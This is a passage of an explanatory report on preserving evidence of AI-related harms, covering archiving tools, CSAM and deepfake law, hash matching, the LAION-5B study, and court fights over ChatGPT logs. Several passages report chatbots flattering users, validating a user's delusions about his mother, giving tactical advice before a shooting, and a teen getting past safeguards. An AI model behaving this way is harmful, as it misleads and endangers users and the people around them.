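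EU law may make the signals more common. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI tools to mark their output in a form that computers can read. Tools already on the market had until early December to comply, so the September test came too soon to show the full effect. The duty applies to tool providers, and a platform may still strip the mark.

The way an investigator saves a file can also destroy evidence. The Decoder found that the download button in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept the C2PA data, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. When time allows, an investigator should save the file in more than one way and hash each version.

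### Tools and how they fail

Webrecorder's browser extension, ArchiveWeb.page, records pages as the user visits them. It suits someone like Ortiz, who has one post to save and little time. It can sign the archive, but the signature shows only that the holder of a certain key created it. An institution can instead sign with the certificate for its web domain, which ties the archive to a known organisation. The procedure that Kreymer and colleagues describe then requires the stated creation time to fall within ten minutes of an outside timestamp. According to Webrecorder's *An update on the WACZ format* (2023), Starling Lab used this approach for a tweet in an Associated Press article, so readers can check who archived the tweet even if its author deletes it.

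Larger investigations need automation. Bellingcat's Auto Archiver takes links from a spreadsheet, saves the posts and videos, and records there whether each attempt worked. The figure in beSpacific's *The Open Source Tool That Has Preserved 150,000 Pieces of Online Evidence* is Bellingcat's count since the tool's public launch in 2022. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the tool also sends links to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine as a backup. The Wayback Machine keeps public copies of web pages, which are valuable in court because the Internet Archive usually has no interest in the case.

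Many of these tools don't work on pages that require a login. The Wayback Machine visits pages without logging in, so it generally can't save a post that only members can see. An extension in the investigator's own browser can, but a WARC stores the browser's requests, which may include details of the investigator's account. Ortiz avoided this by not logging in. An investigator who has to log in should use a separate account, record its name and check the file before sharing it.

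Platforms can also block the programs that archives use to collect pages (crawlers), or change their sites in ways that break archiving tools. The Auto Archiver relies on a separate component for many sites, and Bellingcat's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that coverage depends on which components the user has switched on. An automated capture can appear to succeed and still contain a login screen or a video that won't play, so someone has to open the copy while the original is still online.

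A group that archives with free software still has to pay for storage, backups and staff who can keep the tools running, possibly for decades. Commercial products such as Hunchly, which records an investigator's browsing, come with technical support, but outsiders often can't inspect their code. The Protocol warns that a free tool may lose its developers or make money by selling users' data, and that the opposing side in a trial may challenge any tool. It therefore advises investigators to find out who owns a tool, who has audited it and where it stores data. For example, a team that keeps its links in a Google spreadsheet has given Google a list of what it is investigating.

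A public archive may remove its copy on request. The Internet Archive accepts removal requests from website owners and others, and a person shown in a deepfake may have a strong reason to make one. Intimate images should not go in a public archive at all, and even with a political video, an investigator should also keep a private copy. If the public copy disappears, the investigator can still use its hash to check whether another file is identical, but can't rebuild the video from the hash.

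## What can be kept when holding the material is a crime or a new injury?

In the invented example, Maria Ortiz archived the fake election video. If she had found the fake nude of the 14-year-old instead, saving it could have been a crime. The precautions that make an archive trustworthy would have made matters worse, because her three backups would have been three more illegal images and every colleague who opened the file to check it would have been another person looking at the girl.

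An archive of adults' intimate images is more often lawful than one of CSAM, but each researcher who opens an image is another stranger looking at the person shown. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt argue in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that AI-generated CSAM does harm as soon as someone creates it, while other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it. That distinction is too sharp for sexual deepfakes of adults, since creating one is already an offence under UK law. Deleting either kind of image later doesn't undo the harm, but storing it risks causing more.

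### What researchers may lawfully hold

| | CSAM | Intimate images of adults |
|---|---|---|
| US | Possession is a federal crime, with no exception for research | Federal law punishes publishing them or threatening to |
| UK | Possession is a crime without a legitimate reason; the defences for making a copy are narrower | Creating, requesting and sharing deepfakes are crimes |
| EU | Countries must punish possession but may allow a scientific defence | Countries have until June 2027 to make publishing them a crime |

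US law is the strictest for researchers. It has a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images, promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, and lets nobody else see them. That protects a person who finds an image by accident, but nobody could run an archive under it. The law also covers altered pictures, and according to Stanford CIS (2025), using a computer to create CSAM of real children has been a federal crime for almost three decades.

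Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concludes that the US Constitution protects some AI-generated child sexual abuse material as speech, but not faked pornographic images of real teenage girls. Researchers would be unwise to rely on this distinction, because they often can't tell from a realistic picture whether the child in it exists.

In the UK, a person charged with possessing an indecent image of a child has a defence if they can prove a legitimate reason for having it. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), English judges accepted that genuine research could be such a reason, but told courts to be sceptical. The defence doesn't cover making an image, and English courts treat deliberately downloading an image as making one. A researcher who saves a file from the web therefore needs one of the narrower defences, which are mainly for criminal investigations and the security services.

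The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish possession of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "without right". Its recitals let each country provide a defence for scientific or similar purposes, so a project that is lawful in one member state may be criminal in another. Developers and researchers who release AI models could also be liable for CSAM that other people make with them. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) finds that this liability can depend on the type of image, the moderation policy and the model's intended purpose.

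Adults' intimate images raise fewer problems under criminal law, but a European university that stored them would still have to comply with data-protection law.

### The UK's plan for authorised testing

Anyone who tests whether an AI model can produce CSAM commits an offence if it does. Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing for CSAM, extreme pornography or NCII. Most have relied on indirect methods that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls imperfect in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

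Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, let ministers create a defence to this crime through regulations. Parliament must approve the regulations, and a minister must then authorise each tester. As of early December, public reports did not show that ministers had made any regulations, and nobody can use the defence until they do.

AISI expects the government to authorise a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities. It is working with the Home Office on safeguards to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that ministers could charge testers fees and make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions.

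The defence covers testing whether a technology was made to create illegal material, or could create it, so it would do little to protect people who archive removed content. A university that wanted to store the Grok images and study X's removals would probably not be covered. An earlier version of the power expressly mentioned keeping information in connection with tests, but the final text doesn't, so the regulations will have to specify whether a tester may keep the images or only the prompts and a record of the result.

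The United States has no equivalent. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possession, but Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that this gives no protection from stricter federal law. A Senate bill from July 2025 would create a voluntary framework for finding CSAM in training data and limit the civil liability of developers who follow it. The bill had made no progress since its introduction, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025).

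### Matching an image without sharing it

A service can recognise an image it has never stored if someone gives it the image's hash. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, so services also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image.

PDQ, an image-matching method that Meta released, for example, shrinks a picture to a small grey version and measures its broad patterns of light and dark. It then writes a code of 256 ones and zeros, each recording whether one pattern is stronger than the median. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their codes differ. Unrelated pictures differ at about 128 positions on average, while a resized copy may differ at only a few. Services commonly treat 31 or fewer differences as a match.

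StopNCII, which the UK charity SWGfL runs for adults, uses such codes. A woman selects the picture on her phone, which computes the hash. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, which compare it with what people upload. The picture never leaves her phone, but she needs a copy to hash, and she won't have one if a platform removed the only post before she saved it.

Take It Down, which is run by NCMEC and is separate from the US act of the same name, works the same way for images of people under 18. Children in the UK can also use Report Remove to send the image to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose analysts may lawfully view it. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes fake or manipulated images as an increasingly prominent threat among the young people who report.

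To build the main child-protection hash lists, an authorised analyst looks at an image and classifies it. Companies then receive only the hash, so thousands of moderators don't have to see the same picture. In November 2026 the UK regulator Ofcom extended hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

The UK is also setting up an official register for intimate images. The legal provisions took effect in June. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that ministers can introduce penalties of up to £3 million for services that fail to act on registered images.

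### What hashes and counts can show

A researcher could use a log of hash matches to find out how often people tried to repost an image, how soon after its removal, and on which services, without seeing the image. The log can't show who is in the image, whether that person consented, or whether an AI system made it.

False matches become a problem when a service checks many uploads. Suppose it checks 100 million a day, of which 200 are copies of listed images. If its software catches 90% of the copies and wrongly matches one in a million of the other pictures, it will flag 180 copies and about 100 other pictures, so more than a third of the matches would be wrong. A researcher who counted matches as incidents would overstate the number of incidents, and a service that removed every match without review would take down lawful pictures.

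Cropping or mirroring a picture can change its code enough to avoid a match. A service can catch more of these copies by allowing larger differences between codes, but it will then get more false matches.

AI creates a larger gap because an undressing app can turn the same school photograph into a new picture each time, and the hash of a new picture isn't on any list. Hash matches therefore measure how much known material recirculates but are poor evidence of how much new material people are making.

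Hash lists need protection too. Someone with a list could keep altering an image until it no longer matched, and software can sometimes reconstruct a blurred version of a picture from its perceptual hash.

Counts by people who are allowed to view the material fill part of the gap. According to a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies it found 13 in 2024. Some of the rise could reflect where analysts looked, but it is too large to attribute to better searching alone. The IWF also found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

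Reports from platforms are less reliable on this point. NCMEC's reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI", but Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) describes interviews in which researchers learned that some platforms don't tick it consistently. A count of ticked boxes will therefore miss some AI-generated files, even when the platform knew how they were made.

### How Stanford studied LAION-5B

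The non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, for training image generators. The list contains no pictures, so developers download them from the links. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, used parts of the list.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, set out to measure how much CSAM those links led to. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, US law did not allow his team at the Stanford Internet Observatory to view suspected images to verify them. The team instead used matching services to compare the images with perceptual and cryptographic hashes of known material. It also used classifiers and similarity searches to find likely images that hash matching had missed. Authorized outside bodies, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection,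 then checked these candidates.

The outside checks confirmed 1,008 images, about one in every 5.8 million entries. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) explains that the team evaluated only a subset of the files, so this count is a minimum and the dataset probably linked to many more. Hash lists also miss abuse images that no analyst has seen before, and nobody can check an image that is no longer at its link.

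LAION withdrew its datasets in December 2023, telling Fortune (2023) that it wanted to make sure they were safe before republishing them. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study. It found them by comparing its list with links and hashes from child-protection organisations, so it didn't have to look at the pictures either.

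Withdrawing the list did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. The withdrawal also made it harder for other researchers to check what Stable Diffusion had been trained on, at least for the eight months before the cleaned version appeared.

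The study is good evidence that abuse images were in the training data, but it didn't measure how much they contributed to what the models can produce. A model may be able to combine what it learned from lawful pictures of children and from adult pornography, so removing abuse images from the data may not be enough to stop it from generating them. The study was possible only because LAION had published its links, so outsiders can't audit a company's secret training data this way.

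The same division of labour could provide an outside check on CCDH's judgement that 101 Grok images likely showed children. Hash lists would be little help because the pictures were new. But IWF analysts could examine all 101 and publish only how many were criminal, how many were lawful and how many appeared to show adults. Someone authorised to hold the pictures would have to keep them until the analysts had examined them.

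### What victims should record before asking for removal

Support services such as the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline generally tell adults to collect evidence before reporting a post. The advice for children is different, because copying the image may be illegal.

| | If the person shown is an adult | If the person shown is under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Web address, account name, date and time | Write them down | Write them down |
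| The image | Take a screenshot and store it privately | Don't copy, photograph or forward it; tell the police or a hotline where it is |
| Threats and other messages | Save them | Save text that contains no sexual image |
| An image already on a phone | Keep it until the police and any lawyer have what they need | Don't send it to anyone; ask the police before deleting it |
| Blocking further copies | StopNCII | Take It Down or, in the UK, Report Remove |

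UK guidance for schools tells staff never to view, copy, print, share, store or save such images of pupils. This protects the child from more viewers and the teacher from prosecution, but it can leave the school with little evidence to act on. In Lafourche Parish, a photograph supported the girl's account. If it showed the picture on the boy's screen, standard advice would have been not to take it. It would have been safer to record the boy's name, the time and the witnesses' names, and to ask the police to secure his phone quickly.

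The advice is hard for someone in distress to follow. She has to search for pictures of herself, look at them again and record each copy, while other people can still save them. If she spends two hours doing this and the post's half-life is 24 hours, about 6% of the remaining exposure will happen in that time. With a half-life of one hour, 75% will. For a fast-spreading post, she should save the address and one screenshot, report it at once and ask the platform to preserve its copy. If she is an adult, a friend can find and record the copies for her, but then one more person sees them.

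A victim who reports the material before learning about preserving evidence has done nothing wrong. Most people would do the same, and the platform can preserve the file and its records far more easily than she can.

### The dangers of keeping a store

A breach can expose every person in an archive at once. In July 2025, outsiders obtained about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 selfies and identity documents, from Tea, an app on which women shared warnings about men they had dated. The company said it had kept the older data to meet law-enforcement requirements on cyberbullying. A store of intimate images would be a more attractive target, and a single file would be enough to blackmail someone.

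Encryption offers less protection against people authorized to view the material. The FTC alleged in 2023 that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had watched thousands of recordings of women in private spaces such as bedrooms, and that Ring didn't stop him until a colleague noticed. An archive can require two people to approve each viewing and have a supervisor review alerts about unusual searches.

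Content moderators, police officers and data labellers have reported psychological harm from viewing abuse material. An archive can limit this harm by using hashes to avoid repeat viewing and by showing small, greyscale or blurred versions first. People still have to judge new images, and AI generation increases the number of them.

Police may also need outside companies to store their files. A US bill, the Safe Cloud Storage Act, would protect approved cloud companies from civil claims and criminal charges when they hold CSAM for law-enforcement agencies, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026. Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) lists the bill's arrival in the House the next day as the latest action.

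Once a store exists, its owner can find new uses for it. The Home Office's Child Abuse Image Database holds millions of files from UK police investigations. According to the factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, software can now check a phone against that database in about 15 seconds, and the act lets border officers make travellers unlock their devices if they reasonably suspect them of carrying CSAM. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent. About 31 produced useful intelligence, and about a third of that intelligence was relevant to child protection.

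Many victims would probably welcome this use. The scan looks only for known files, and the officer gets an alert without seeing the image. But this use goes well beyond solving the case in which police first seized a picture, and the same technique could search for any other list of files. A platform could also use stored NCII to train a detection filter or a commercial product. Rules for an archive therefore need to limit what the material is used for, as well as who can use it.

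### Victims' organisations on retention

Child-protection groups have supported longer storage when the purpose is to catch offenders. Thorn, a US group that builds tools against child sexual abuse, backed the law that made US platforms keep reported CSAM for a year instead of 90 days, because investigators often needed more time. Survivors may also want police to keep and match images for financial reasons. US courts must generally order each person convicted of trading or possessing a victim's images to pay her at least $3,000, but she can claim only if someone identifies her in the offender's collection.

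The case against retention starts with survivors' fears. In an international survey that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published in 2017, nearly 70% of respondents worried that someone who had seen images of their abuse would recognise them. For them, even a secure archive is another place where those images exist. The IWF warns that AI tools let offenders victimise survivors "all over again with just a few clicks", but it supports authorised testing because such testing could stop new images at the source. That reasoning supports controlled research, but only weakly supports keeping old images.

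Campaigners for adult victims in the UK have pressed for deletion, partly because courts had let some convicted abusers keep devices that still held the images. The new act will let courts order offenders to delete intimate images, with up to five years in prison for refusing (Tang, 2026, *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders*; text of the act). These orders were not yet in force in the version of the act published after June. Offenders won't have to delete anything until the time to appeal has passed or any appeal is over.

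Victims' groups can support both positions without contradicting themselves, because a victim may want the police to keep an image and her abuser to lose it. She has less reason to want a platform or a university to keep it. If either keeps a copy, she should at least know that it exists, who can open it and when it will be deleted.

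## What must be saved when the harm happened in a private chat or the model has changed?

When a chatbot feeds a user's delusions or helps him plan an attack, the conversation may exist only in his account and on the company's servers, and he may have deleted it or died. There is no post to take down or for others to save, as there usually is with a deepfake. The company may also have changed the model since, so an investigator who types the same question could get a harmless answer even though the user got a dangerous one a month earlier.

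### What it takes to reconstruct a conversation

Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep three groups of records for investigators: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the system used. They wrote about AI agents, but the list also applies to the many chatbots that now search the web and use information from earlier chats. For a private conversation, the records would include roughly the following.

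| Record | What an investigator can establish with it |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, with times | Who raised the dangerous subject, and how the exchange developed |
| Saved memories and uploaded files | Whether material from outside the conversation shaped the answer |
| Exact model version and settings | Which system to test |
| Hidden instructions from the developer | Whether the developer's own wording encouraged the answer |
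| Web pages and tool results | Whether the harmful information came from another source |
| Safety flags and reviewers' notes | What the company knew, when, and what it decided |

A user can save the conversation, but usually only the company has the exact model version, the hidden instructions and the reviewers' notes. Without these, an investigator may not be able to tell a badly trained model from a badly instructed one, because both can produce the same words.

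*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes methods for working out why a single incident happened, a field it calls undeveloped. One earlier experiment used language models to build fault trees, diagrams that trace a harm back to its possible causes, which were inferred from incident reports. If a report is based on a newspaper article whose reporter never saw the log, the tree can list plausible causes but can't show which one was real.

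### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one partly at random. The answers can still vary when this randomness is turned off. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with it off and got 80 different answers. They explained in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the server's arithmetic changed slightly with the number of requests it was processing together.

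An investigator therefore has to repeat a test many times. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p*, the chance of missing it in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the probability is 1%, 100 attempts will miss it 37% of the time, and the investigator needs about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company that runs 100 tests and sees no dangerous answers has ruled out only rates above about 3%. At that rate, a million similar conversations would produce about 30,000 dangerous answers.

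The test must also start from the original conversation, because the model's input includes everything earlier in it. With the full log, an investigator can give the model everything that came before the harmful answer, then generate the next answer several hundred times. This would show whether the harmful answer was rare or typical at that point. If only a screenshot of the last message was saved, the investigator has to invent the earlier conversation.

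Even a perfect chat log is of limited use if the investigator tests the wrong version of the model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more flattering and more inclined to validate users' doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, so someone who tested "GPT-4o" in May was testing a different version under the same name.

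### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The largest lawsuit over stored chats is about copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT reproduced them. The Times and other publishers wanted the chat logs to measure how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By 13 May, OpenAI had still not said that it would, so she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied to future deletions, including those that users requested or that privacy laws might require.

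OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) reports that the order suspended that deletion for users of ChatGPT's free and paid consumer plans, its Team plan, and most customers of the API, which developers use to build on OpenAI's models. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or business customers with no-storage agreements.

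Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, objected that the order broke the company's privacy promises to users on the publishers' speculation that they might find something useful. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to narrow the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

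Both sides had reasonable arguments. If infringers delete more of their chats than other users do, the remaining chats will underrepresent infringement, the same survivorship bias found in a sample of posts collected late. But people also delete chats about an illness or a failing marriage, and the order required those to be kept too. The loss of privacy was large because the publishers were looking for a pattern across all users. A court investigating one death can usually name the account it wants preserved.

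OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had listed. Lightcap said in an October update that the stored data dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could open it.

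### The dispute over 20 million chats

The publishers' sample came from older conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion chats, then asked for 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024.

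OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample. In January 2026, Judge Stein upheld the order to produce it, finding that the magistrate had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). The law firm Pearl Cohen's note *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) attributes that finding to three safeguards: the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could use it.

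Removing those details led to a new dispute. OpenAI had used an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing, the magistrate judge said this was over a thousand for each of about 15.4 million logs and told the company that the redactions had made the data unusable. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions a week later. In March she ordered it to agree with the publishers on how to protect users' privacy and then produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases.

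In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their central allegation was that the company was hiding important evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In their brief, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order. They say it had to replace over a million chats in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also accuse it of telling the court that it could not search its logs when it had already searched them.

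These are one side's allegations, and long passages of the public brief are blacked out. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI's chronology of the lawsuit, which runs to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion.

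Replacing deleted chats keeps a sample the same size but can leave it biased. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20 million selected chats contain copied articles, and that a million chats are deleted. If the deletions are random, about 50 of the 1,000 are lost, and a million random replacements will contain about 50 others. If people who copied articles deleted half of those chats, 500 are lost and the replacements contain only about 26 others. A count based on the final sample would then be little more than half the true figure. A study of self-harm or violence would have the same problem if users deleted their most alarming conversations.

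### Families who need the log

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They had found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, so they could quote them in their complaint. OpenAI used the same chat history in its defense. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that a "full reading" showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had told him to seek help more than 100 times.

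A court would want to know whether the chatbot's warnings came before or after the dangerous advice, whether it kept talking about suicide after warning him, and how Adam responded. Establishing this requires the conversations in order, not just a few terrible answers or a count of helpline referrals. OpenAI filed its extracts under seal, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025), so the public can't use them to check the company's account. Sealing protects Adam's privacy, but it also leaves an incident database to rely on what each side chose to quote.

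The estate of Suzanne Adams had less evidence. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had made public some of his ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot agreed that his mother was monitoring him. But Fortune (2025) notes that these chats contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself. Her estate alleges that OpenAI declined to provide the full history.

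The missing chats might show ChatGPT encouraging the killing, which would help the family's case, or urging Soelberg to see a doctor, which would help OpenAI's. As long as only OpenAI can read them, it can plan its defense using information the family lacks. Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court, and a judge has let that case run alongside the Adams family's suit in state court, according to Courthouse News. Because the account was his, Soelberg's estate may have a stronger claim to its contents than the estate of the person he killed, but a court can order a company to produce relevant records to either.

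Logs sometimes reach the public through reporters. A Mother Jones reporter obtained the ChatGPT logs of the defendant in a mass shooting at Florida State University and found that ChatGPT had given him tactical advice just before he opened fire (*Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, 2026). The logs are much better evidence than a lawyer's summary, but researchers can't count on a reporter getting them in the next case.

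### Accounts the company had already closed

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Roostselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. The company had considered alerting the police but decided against it, and contacted them only after the shooting, according to the Associated Press (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", Michigan Public (2026) reported.

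Victims' families have sued, and their case depends on other records as well as the user's conversations. They allege that she opened a second account after the ban and kept talking to ChatGPT. To test this, a court would need records that link the two accounts, such as email addresses, payment details or device data. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes a further allegation from September, that officials responsible for public relations overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. The best evidence for testing that allegation would be the team's internal messages and the record of who made the decision.

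Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule has exceptions for legal and security reasons, and the company still had enough information about the account to go to the police in February. The order in the copyright lawsuit over newspaper articles may also have helped. It was in force from May to September 2025, and OpenAI had to keep the June conversations if it would otherwise have deleted them in those months. Families in a future case can't count on a similar order being in force.

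A stalking case in San Francisco shows why a company should also keep the records of bans it reverses. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged a man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The next day a member of the safety team reviewed the account and restored it, although it contained the names of people he was targeting. His former girlfriend alleges that he used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports about her and that it encouraged him to threaten her with death. In April 2026 a judge ordered that the account stay blocked and gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand the chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

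That order covered one man's account and took less than one business day to obtain, according to a statement criticising OpenAI. It is a better model for cases of personal harm than the order in the Times case, because it put nobody else's conversations at risk. But it depended on her learning, before OpenAI deleted the logs, that he used ChatGPT.

### Services designed to keep nothing

In August 2026 Anthropic began to restrict its no-storage agreements. It announced that business customers using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, would have to let it store their data for 30 days. Anthropic argued that it needed the data to detect attacks spread over several requests, and acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

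OpenAI was testing a different approach, Private Safety Processing, with early business customers. Its software looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the text. The conversations stay on the customer's machines, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with a key the customer controls.

A warning signal could stop an attack while it is happening, but it provides little evidence afterwards. An investigator could learn that the software raised an alarm at 15:10, but would still need the customer's copy to find out what the model wrote and whether the alarm was justified. If the customer is the suspect, or has deleted its copy, nobody can check whether the alarm was justified.

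The system doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT users, but OpenAI has also said it plans to encrypt their messages so that even the company can't read them. Automated checks would pass only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. Encryption would protect millions of people from a leak or an order like the one in the Times case. But a grieving family would then depend on the dead person's phone and password, plus whatever the automated checks had escalated. Letting users name someone who could unlock their chats after death would reduce this loss of evidence without giving the company access.

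### What the law requires after an incident

The record-keeping rules in the EU's AI Act will cover few private chats. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the company that supplies such a system and the organisation that uses it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. "High-risk" covers uses such as screening job applicants and assessing who gets credit, so a general chatbot that a teenager confides in will usually fall outside it.

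Article 73 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Paragraph 6 also requires the supplier to investigate, but it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

This rule gives evidence limited protection, because the supplier has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission. The supplier could also argue that an urgent repair is a corrective measure, which the same paragraph requires, rather than an investigation. Saving a complete copy of the old version before installing the repair would preserve the evidence, but Article 73 doesn't explicitly require it.

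These duties have little practical effect yet. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment to the act postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and require logs. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models matter more for chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. The accompanying voluntary code of practice asks developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years. But a company starts gathering this documentation once it learns of an incident,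 and a family may discover the conversations long after the company has deleted them.

US state laws on reporting AI incidents mostly cover disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term mostly covers stolen models, loss of control and catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so one user's suicide would not normally count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting similar incidents.

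California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is closer to the Raine case. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A regulator could use that figure to spot an operator that never makes referrals, but not to find out what happened in any conversation. None of these three laws sets a general rule for how long companies must keep users' chats.

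State officials can also demand records under their general powers. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August about a July security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The subpoena defines the incident partly by OpenAI's blog post "as that blog post existed as of August 6, 2026", so OpenAI can't narrow the questions by editing the post. Other investigators could take the same simple precaution.

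### Keeping the model that caused the harm

The laws above cover logs in much more detail than models, but an investigator can't tell from a log how often a model would have given the same answer. To find out, they need the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output. Storing them is cheap, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes and fit on a single disk. Running the model again is harder because it requires expensive chips and software that still supports it.

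In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gave several reasons, including research on older models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have interests of their own. The commitment was not made mainly to investigate harm, and it gives outsiders no right to test a stored model. It is also unclear whether the commitment covers every small update, and some updates are replaced quickly. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, lasted only a few days.

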